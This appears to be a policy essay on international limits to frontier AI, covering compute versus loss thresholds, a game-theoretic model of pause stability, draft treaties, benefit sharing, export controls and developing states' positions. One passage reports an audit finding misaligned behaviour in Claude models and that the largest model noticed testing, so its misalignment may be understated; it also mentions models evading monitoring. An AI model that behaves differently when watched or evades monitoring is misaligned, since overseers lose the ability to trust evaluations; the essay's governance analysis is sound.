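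Anthropic's own figures suggest that the problem already exists. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above that number, even without slowing its research. California's and New York's safety laws use the same number to define frontier models. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold one-tenth as high.

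Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies use it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. A ceiling on single training runs doesn't directly limit any of these uses. The leader can run a thousand experiments below the ceiling while a latecomer runs fifty, and find better methods sooner.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines whether language models would keep improving if computing power stayed at its present level, and distinguishes advances that depend on compute from those that don't. If the most valuable new methods need a lot of compute, restricting hardware slows everyone's progress, but a ceiling on single training runs leaves the countries with the most chips ahead. If the methods need little compute, latecomers can find them too, and the ceiling no longer limits anyone's progress.

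A compute ceiling also favours developers that already train efficiently, and these may not be the leaders. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped xAI's Grok 4 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was nearly as capable.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means a better model, and unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in methods. Kaplan wrote his article in reply to this proposal. He finds loss very useful for research but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

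Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Companies could also make their loss look worse and give up almost no revenue, because customers don't choose models by their loss.

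Kaplan's other worry is that companies would respond by giving smaller models much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He offers some early evidence. Among four recent Claude models, Anthropic's automated audit found the most misaligned behaviour in the smallest (a score of 3.19) and the least in the largest (2.67). But the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so the audit may understate its misalignment.

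Any of these measures will stop some companies sooner than others, so each company has reason to prefer one that stops its rivals first. Outsiders can't easily check who would benefit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different data. Kaplan would rather track several things, including what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems better for catching dangerous models, but it would be harder to write into a treaty than a single number and would give a suspicious latecomer more to dispute.

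### A model of a pause between a leader and a follower

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries could keep up a pause. In his scenario, the leader's AI has just become able to automate machine learning engineering, and the race ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would take 18 months to reach that point at full speed, and the follower starts six months behind.

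The follower progresses through its own research and through knowledge that leaks from the leader. Leaks close 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so they contribute less as the gap narrows and nothing once the follower catches up. At the start, they supply 81% of the follower's progress.

A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because the follower runs out of things to copy. In a simplified version, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, and leaked knowledge closes a share *d* of the gap *G* each month:

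- lead before the halt, in months = *G* / (*a* + *dG*)
- time to catch up after the halt = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

If leaks initially contribute about four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the lead. A six-month lead then lasts about 12 months, compared with six if nothing leaks. The illustration above probably shows the latecomer catching up too quickly, because it assumes the latecomer keeps its full speed after the leader stops.

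The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% from the two figures. If the true catch-up time is shorter, leaks matter less and a leader has less time to stop alone before rivals catch up.

In this scenario, the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Pausing that long and using the time for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 36 months, it falls to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the race somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

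Slowing the leader without stopping it can raise the total risk. Gan tests a rule that holds the leader's monthly risk below a fixed level. The rule cuts the risk from the leader's programme alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the total from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the leader's systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels. A limit that binds only the leader may therefore be worse than no limit, depending on when it binds.

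Neither country does any capabilities research during the pause that both accept in the model, so the gap between them stays the same. But the pause becomes harder to maintain over time because both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that each country's stock doubles every six months, so a follower that secretly restarts late in the pause has more chips and needs less time to reach the leader's level than one that restarts early.

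| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Is the agreement still worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

The last column depends on the cost of inspections. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for advancing while the other side fails to respond, and 1.0 for an open race. Suppose inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a country that cheats before it is too late. On average, cheating gets that country 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, which costs more. In month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and inspections begin to cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement.

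The agreement lasts until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but never starts if they cost twice as much. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and each can check that the other is doing it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's main figures, the pause would need much cheaper inspections, a limit on chips or some other addition to last that long.

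Gan's results put fairness in conflict with stability. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, could catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts. At the standard inspection cost, no agreement with it would hold. If the two countries are also equal in ability, cheating puts one of them ahead at once, and an agreement is possible only if a decisive lead is at least about seven months. A common ceiling brings the latecomer level with the leader, which removes the gap that gave the leader time to react, so it would need better inspections than a freeze does.

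The dates deserve little weight. Gan says he chose the game's values, inspection cost and probabilities as illustrations. When he replaces the game's risks with the scenario's, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If an unrestrained race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the countries have less to gain from stopping, and the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

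The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the scenario, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish first, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have much less to fear from cheating.

The shrinking window seems more robust than the dates, because it requires only that chips keep accumulating while research stops. It suggests that a long pause should limit chips as well as training. If chips double every three months instead of six, the agreement in Gan's main example ends in month 10.9.

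Anthropic's disclosure about training compute makes secret programmes look easier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls it bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Plan A would make new training methods public, assuming that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. If frontier training needs fewer chips than Plan A's designers thought, more groups of chips could escape notice, and one reply concludes that the pause could not last as long. Another says the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, since the disclosure refers to "most" Claude models, which may not include the strongest ones. That is a fair point, and Anthropic has not published the training compute for each model.

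### When a latecomer gains from a limit

McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose binding limits on American AI and warn in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that other countries would use such limits to catch up or even race ahead. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, instead asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Both worries can be right because they concern different kinds of limits. An American halt that did not bind China would let China catch up, while a freeze that held both countries where they are would keep China behind.

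A latecomer deciding whether to accept a limit has to compare it with what would happen without one, as Japan did in 1922. The next table uses the same invented figures, including the leader's gain of 12 points a year, but varies the latecomer's speed.

| Latecomer's speed | Leader's lead after three years with no limit | With a freeze in place | With a common ceiling at 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 19 | 7 | Level after 29 months |
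| 12 points a year | 7 | 7 | Level after 19 months |
| 16 points a year | −5 | 7 | Level after 14 months |

A latecomer advancing more slowly than the leader gains from either limit, because the gap would otherwise widen. One advancing faster loses from a freeze, which stops it from taking the lead it expected. It loses less under a common ceiling, because it can still catch up. A freeze keeps the gap steady for a latecomer that is keeping pace, but denies it any ability above its present level, so it should prefer the ceiling.

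A government may not know which row it is in. American export controls were meant to keep China in the top row, but Amir points out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei phones within a year of tighter controls. The Chinese government could read this as evidence that China will catch up, and refuse terms it would accept if it were more pessimistic.

A latecomer may also fear that the leader will lose control of its systems, which would harm everyone, or use them against the latecomer. A freeze reduces both risks, although the leader keeps whatever weapons its existing models can provide. A country with no realistic hope of reaching the frontier has the most to gain from a freeze, since it gives up nothing it could have built.

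Gan's numbers roughly show how much this fear could change the decision. Gan values survival at 1 and full control over powerful AI at another 4, and assumes that each country gets half of that control with or without an agreement. Suppose instead that a freeze leaves the latecomer with only 20%. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% in a race and 10% under an agreement. Leaving out the cost of inspections, the latecomer should then accept the freeze unless it expects to get more than about 68% of control by racing. But a latecomer that thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% either way should refuse if it expects more than about 37%. Two governments with the same prospects in the race could therefore reasonably give opposite answers because they disagree about the danger.

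The leader can also change the latecomer's alternative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to slow down and supports three American bills to restrain China's access to AI hardware. He argues that the American lead is large enough to leave room for reasonable precautions. Gan's model supports the general idea, since halving the leaks from leader to follower adds almost three months to the follower's catch-up time, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds a little over one month.

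Beijing could see this combination as the United States offsetting its own slowdown by slowing China more. Tighter controls might still make China more willing to accept a limit, because an open race would look worse. But they would also give China reason to think the limit was meant to keep it behind, and to insist on access to chips as part of any deal.

### Start-ups and established firms

The same argument goes on inside the United States between start-ups and the largest AI companies. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic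 is winning the race it wants to slow. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, so the proposal had support from several companies already in a strong position.

A common ceiling on AI gives nobody the power to keep new companies out. A start-up below the ceiling can continue to grow, while the leaders can no longer outspend it to build something better. Airline regulation, the usual historical warning about regulatory capture, worked differently. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The board could keep a new airline out however safe its planes were.

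The airline case is a much better objection to a freeze in place, which would hold a new company at zero, and to any rule that requires a regulator to approve each developer. It also applies to rules with large fixed costs. Audits and paperwork costing $10 million a year would take a tenth of a start-up's $100 million budget, but a thousandth of a larger company's $10 billion budget.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, makes roughly this complaint about a bill that Anthropic drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. The cost of reaching that threshold partly supports him. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed needs about seven million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour,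 that costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can already raise.

But a higher threshold would miss frontier models, if most of Anthropic's really fall below 10^26. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will exceed any fixed threshold, while better methods will let developers build dangerous models that stay under it. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would better separate frontier developers from ordinary companies, though it could still miss a very efficient small developer.

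Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the same draft from the other side. He thinks it is weaker than a rival bill in Congress, might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and reads like a victory for Anthropic's business interests. Hashim and Sacks could both be right, because a law can benefit established firms by demanding paperwork that small companies struggle to afford without stopping large ones from doing anything they want.

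Companies might instead agree among themselves to slow down, but they would risk breaking antitrust law. The large AI firms have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among rivals to hold back better products would normally be illegal for good reason. One difference is that an ordinary cartel restricts what it sells to raise the price, whereas the company in Dean and Larsen's example has more computing power for its customers during the slowdown. Customers would mainly lose the better models they would otherwise have had.

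Sacks would rather have the leaders restrain themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told both companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he prefers product liability to an approval regime. For start-ups, this would amount to a staggered halt with no fixed end, in which the largest companies slow down and everyone else continues. This favors challengers, but it would not stop them from going past the point where the leaders thought it prudent to slow down.

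Anthropic has since taken a small step of this kind. According to 凤凰网, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment instead. A start-up two years behind gains almost nothing from a six-week delay, though OpenAI, which is much closer, might gain a good deal.

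## What latecomers would be offered in return

A latecomer that expects to lose from a limit on AI might still accept it if the leaders offered enough in return, just as India joined the Montreal Protocol once it had a fund. The published drafts of an AI treaty offer very little. Their main purpose is to prevent human extinction, so they cover inspections at length and compensation in a sentence or two. Other writers have proposed more generous terms, but most of these would either let the leaders take back what they gave or help recipients build the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.

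### What the draft treaties contain

The oldest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. Two drafts from 2025 have links to MIRI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. MIRI's own researchers published a later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar cap and asks how it should end.

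| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training cap** | 10^24 for everyone | 10^24 for everyone, and 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^24 for everyone | Equal, level left open |
| **Existing models above the cap** | Illegal to own or use | Usable | Usable | Probably usable |
| **Chips** | Owners keep and report them | Owners keep them in monitored sites | Owners keep them in monitored sites | Not covered |
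| **Promised benefits** | One sentence about worldwide distribution | Easier chip trade among members, voluntary aid | Access to AI infrastructure | None described |
| **Control** | An agency, to be negotiated later | A council of 15 states | The United States and China, who may add others | A new organisation proposes terms and members decide |
| **Leaving** | Six months' notice | A year's notice, and surrender of large chip clusters | A year, while inspectors neutralise the clusters | Four months' notice; the whole agreement ends after five to seven years |

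These limits are formally the same for every state, and none gives poorer states a higher cap or a later date. The If Anyone Builds It draft would, however, have richer members pay a larger share of the agency's budget, on a scale derived from the UN's.

The cap of 10^24 operations is very low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many, and even Kimi K2 Thinking, which was trained with relatively little compute, took four times as many. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a training run at the cap costs about $1.4 million, so almost any government could pay for one. But the resulting model would probably be worse than the best models that anyone can download for free.

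How the agreement treats existing models matters more than the cap. Scher and colleagues want to preserve current AI applications, so American companies could go on running models that nobody in India could legally train. The shared cap would therefore freeze the current distribution of models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement cedes the American lead. The United States would give up the chance to extend that lead, but its companies would keep their models, customers and chips.

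Miotti's ban on possession is more equal because the leaders would have to delete their models too. In 2026 the ban would probably cover most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so it is hard to imagine the United States signing it.

Scher and colleagues argue that if somebody has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it. That could reduce the leaders' advantage, but inspectors would have to watch much more of what data centres do.

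The If Anyone Builds It draft could also freeze progress in chips. It classes advances in chip fabrication and more efficient chip designs as restricted research, which the agency would either monitor or ban. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but not the machines for making them, and the agency would judge each proposed machine sale partly by the risk that the buyer might leave the treaty. These rules would apply to everyone, but China, whose chips are well behind Nvidia's, could find it very hard to catch up.

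### Who decides, and how a member leaves

The If Anyone Builds It draft gives latecomers the most control. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the executive council with ten elected states. Each member would have one vote and no veto, so the elected states could outvote the permanent members on most questions, including changes to the cap. Scher and colleagues start with only the United States and China on the council, because a small council can react faster and these two have most of the power. That is a good offer to China, but Brazil and India would get a seat only if they were invited.

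A state that left MIRI's If Anyone Builds It treaty would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Other members could still sabotage or bomb its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. These terms make sense for safety, because a state could otherwise collect chips as a member and then leave to race. But nobody could easily make the United States surrender its chips, so in practice the exit terms would bind weaker members much more tightly.

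Finke would make leaving easier by limiting the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke surveyed eight earlier treaties and found that none specified the conditions under which its work would be complete, so there is no good model to copy.

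The proposed conditions cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, but do not require the gap between leaders and latecomers to narrow. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limit to expire could spend the wait preparing to race again. Developers with the most chips would be best able to prepare.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly somebody has built a frontier data centre. Finke wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study require longer notice. Four months is also shorter than the American lead over China of about seven months, so if the United States gave notice, China would probably still be behind when the race resumed.

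### Inducements in the MIRI plan

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since described incentives that might attract more members to the coalition. Members could use its computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid by richer ones. The United States and China would also do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and could face import bans on their AI services.

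Most of these benefits make up for burdens that the agreement creates. A poor country would need help with monitoring costs because it had joined, and it would value supervised computing power more because the treaty restricted other kinds. The If Anyone Builds It draft also lets a member use another member's models only if the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues seem to rely mainly on fear, since they expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks. That may work for a government that shares their view of the danger, but one that doesn't would be giving something up for very little in return.

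### Access, chips, money and a share in a laboratory

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closer to a real bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI for safety, share its benefits and keep the necessary chips from states that refused to join. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, partly because many people in poorer countries think that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises. Members would also give up less than under the MIRI drafts, because the plan relies on safety rules instead of a general halt.

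O'Keefe's main worry is that a state could accept chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then leave the agreement and keep them. Benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient without helping it defect. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also warns that leading states could use the benefits to pressure recipients into policies against their interests.

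The table applies these concerns to the main kinds of offer. The ratings are rough judgements and do not come from either source.

| Offer | Cost to the giver | Can the giver take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Low | Yes, at once | Little, if the owner watches for misuse |
| Time on supervised chips elsewhere | Moderate | Yes, at once | Little |
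| Chips delivered to the recipient | High | Not easily | Yes, unless inspectors can see how people use them |
| A copy of a model | Low | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Money | Whatever the parties agree | Future payments only | Only if it buys chips |
| A share in a joint laboratory | High | Depends on who hosts it | To the researchers who work there |

Most of the offers a recipient can best rely on also spread the capability. Washington can't cut off a recipient that has its own copy of a model, so the recipient can keep using it after a quarrel, but Washington also can't stop the model's misuse.

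Computing power would be fairly cheap to share. One percent of the world's AI chips is equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, five times India's public pool. Renting that many at $2 an hour would cost about $3.5 billion a year, far less than the hundreds of billions needed for a fair fossil fuel phase-out.

Offering access to AI can also be a way to keep a country from building its own. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the American government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". It also recommended data centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the American lead in computing power. This might suit a country that only wants a good AI medical adviser, but one that wants its own frontier industry would have to accept dependence on the country providing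 access.

Allied countries might get more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project in which allies would jointly buy a computing cluster and train a frontier model. They could then use the model over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive a copy and run it for local users. After training, licensed organisations in those countries could also get the chips. A local copy would be harder for the United States to withdraw, but every extra site would need protection from foreign spies.

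A worldwide laboratory would give latecomers a share in future systems as well as present ones. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which contains recommendations to the 2023 British AI safety summit, describes a consortium called MAGIC. It would employ scientists from all member states and be the only organisation allowed to work above the compute cap. It would also have to share the benefits of safe systems worldwide.

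A joint laboratory is probably the most attractive offer to a latecomer that wants equal status, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Its machines have to be in some country, whose government could deny the other members access. Finke points out that the laboratory might become powerful compared with any single member, and that few governments would want to create one. If members made the laboratory a condition for ending the halt and required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the halt in force by refusing.

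Money comes closest to passing all three tests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A donor can stop paying, as the United States did when it left the coal partnerships, but it can't easily recover what an independent fund already holds. A fund also spreads little AI capability as long as exporters control chips. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could use money, or monitored access to its best models, to win agreements that benefit everyone who joins. Neither money nor monitored access would do much to satisfy a government that wants frontier AI for its own defence.

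Few of these offers would interest China, whose agreement matters most. It already has good models and doesn't need subsidised ones. Scher and colleagues offer China joint control of the agreement and a way to check that American companies have stopped.

Treating benefits as payment also faces a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. If that is right, leaders who offered Kenya medical AI in return for its signature would be setting a condition on something they already owed. One of the paper's arguments is based on human rights, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that it loses force once people's basic needs are met. It therefore supports a claim to medical AI much better than a claim to a share of OpenAI's profits.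 They also distinguish a claim to benefit from a claim to a say in how governments control the technology, so a generous fund would not settle who should sit on the council.

### What chip exports show about promises of access

American controls on chip exports are the best available evidence of how reliable access would be, though an imperfect one. The US government designed them largely to hold back a rival, China, and never promised it a supply of chips. Still, anyone who planned around the rules has had to cope with several reversals in two years.

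In January 2025, Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for chip exports. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, stayed cut off (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most countries fell in between, with limits on how many chips they could buy. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* mentions concern even among NATO allies such as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule in May, just before it was due to take effect.

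Policy towards China changed direction just as quickly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, in April 2025. It allowed them again three months later, then began to license a stronger chip, the H200. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials approved licences for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped".

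Even with licences, few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, July 2026) attributes the negligible deliveries to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. But the head of the US export control agency had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

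Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number in the House records. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping them by 17 November. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A promise of access can fail even while the American government officially supports it, and the recipient's own government may be part of the reason.

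Most latecomers are not rivals of the United States, so how it treats other non-rivals is more relevant to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The government cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, so one of them could put chips in a Malaysian data centre without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

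The same rule restricts remote access by requiring data centres to get licences for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. BIS (2026), which issued the rule, wants to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) predicts much closer scrutiny of sales to independent data centres abroad. Remote computing is among the safest things to share because the supplier can cut it off, and the United States has now shown it is willing to do so.

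The government filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. By contrast, a state would have to give a year's notice before leaving the If Anyone Builds It treaty.

A treaty could make access more dependable by giving suppliers a legal duty to provide it. It could also release latecomers from the limit if the supply stopped. The Montreal Protocol has a weaker version of this release, which protects countries that do not receive the promised help. Neither Miotti's treaty nor the *If Anyone Builds It* draft has such a clause, so a latecomer that lost its benefits would still have to obey the limit.

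### What open models already provide

Latecomers already get a lot without any bargain. A government can download an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier, adapt it and keep using it whatever the United States or China does. It can run a copy of a very large model such as Kimi K2 Thinking on sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would be enough for a ministry, though not for a whole country, and the If Anyone Builds It draft would let it operate outside monitored sites.

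Ordinary access to closed models is a weak inducement, because a country that can get a similar model free by waiting four months has little reason to accept inspections in return for using one today. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through the market. Chips are a better offer, since a downloaded model is of little use without enough of them.

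A cap of 10^24 operations would stop developers from training and releasing large new models, so latecomers would get few further improvements for free. Scher and colleagues would let latecomers keep the models they had already downloaded, but Miotti's ban on possession would take away many of those too. A government deciding whether to join should count these losses, along with the loss of any frontier industry it hoped to build.

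Latecomers could still adapt existing models. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows up to 10^23 operations of further training, although the agency would have to review runs above 10^22 first. Training at the upper limit would cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour for an H100, and should be plenty to improve a model's Swahili, for example.

The leaders could also publish the weights of some of their closed models when a halt began, though none of the four drafts includes this option. Doing so would cost the leaders some revenue, but it would narrow the gap without any new training, and latecomers would not have to rely on anyone for continued access. But users could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. The leaders might therefore release only models well behind their best, which would add little to what latecomers can already download.

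## What states behind the AI frontier say about limits

Governments behind the AI frontier mostly ask for access to AI and a say in the rules. Some also want independent testing of the most capable models, and a few are open to slowing their development. None seems to have proposed a specific limit or a date by which anyone would have to stop.

States behind the AI frontier also don't ask for the order that poor fossil fuel producers want, with rich countries stopping first, as African climate negotiators have demanded. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments from September, and no government quoted there asks the United States to stop training models before everyone else. This makes sense from their side, because AI training has no shared limit like the carbon budget. If American companies stopped, Nigeria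 would gain no extra room to train its own models, and it would wait longer for better ones to use.

The table sorts the main positions. Several entries are inferences from very general language.

| | Any cap at all | Unequal limits | Access to AI | Control of the most capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | No clear position | Opposes them | Wants it for developing countries | Wants human control, names no limit |
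| **India** | No clear position | Probably opposes them | Wants it | No clear support for limits |
| **Pakistan** | Open to slowing the frontier | Opposes them | Wants it | Wants humans to limit future capabilities |
| **European Commission** | No clear position | No clear position | Wants its own capacity | Wants testing and capability thresholds |
| **UAE and Bahrain** | No clear position | No clear position | The UAE is buying capacity | Want testing and capability thresholds |
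| **Kenya and South Africa** | No clear position | South Africa wants a role in making the rules | Want it | Want testing and capability thresholds |
| **Nigeria** | Sceptical | No clear position | Wants AI for development | Rejects "paranoia" |
| **Argentina** | Opposes regulating in advance | Opposes limits set by governments | No clear position | No support |

### Pakistan and unequal pacing

Pakistan has stated the objection to unequal limits most clearly. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans should limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He warned that safety could become a way of excluding countries from the technology if a few states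 set the pace while restrictions held others back.

Pakistan could probably accept a common ceiling on these grounds, because it could still advance to the same level as everyone else. A freeze in place would be much closer to what Dar objected to. He didn't draw that distinction, and he may have been thinking more about chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also quotes Pakistan's remark that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". He reads it partly as criticism of American export controls.

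Pakistan has heard safety arguments for restricting technology before. It never joined the NPT, and most exporters have refused for decades to sell it nuclear equipment. Dar's warning draws on that experience, but Pakistan also has diplomatic reasons for making it, because it is a founding member of China's new AI organisation.

### China's equal right to develop

In October 2023 the Chinese government said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also proposes risk assessment, testing and shared emergency responses, alongside open-source models, computing infrastructure and help for developing countries. The plan does not include a cap on training or any provision for a pause.

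Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on the day China published the plan. The organisation began work in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, made the same case to the Security Council in September. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that every country has the right to choose its own AI products. That right would benefit China commercially, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open models and other countries might well choose them.

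In these statements, the states oppose unequal limits and demand access, but they don't rule out a limit that applies equally to everyone. President Xi Jinping also regularly says that AI must stay under human control, and an official Chinese safety framework from 2024 lists loss of control among the risks. But a government can endorse human control and keep training larger models for as long as it believes it can control them.

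### What China and the United States have agreed

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They held the first dialogue in September. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

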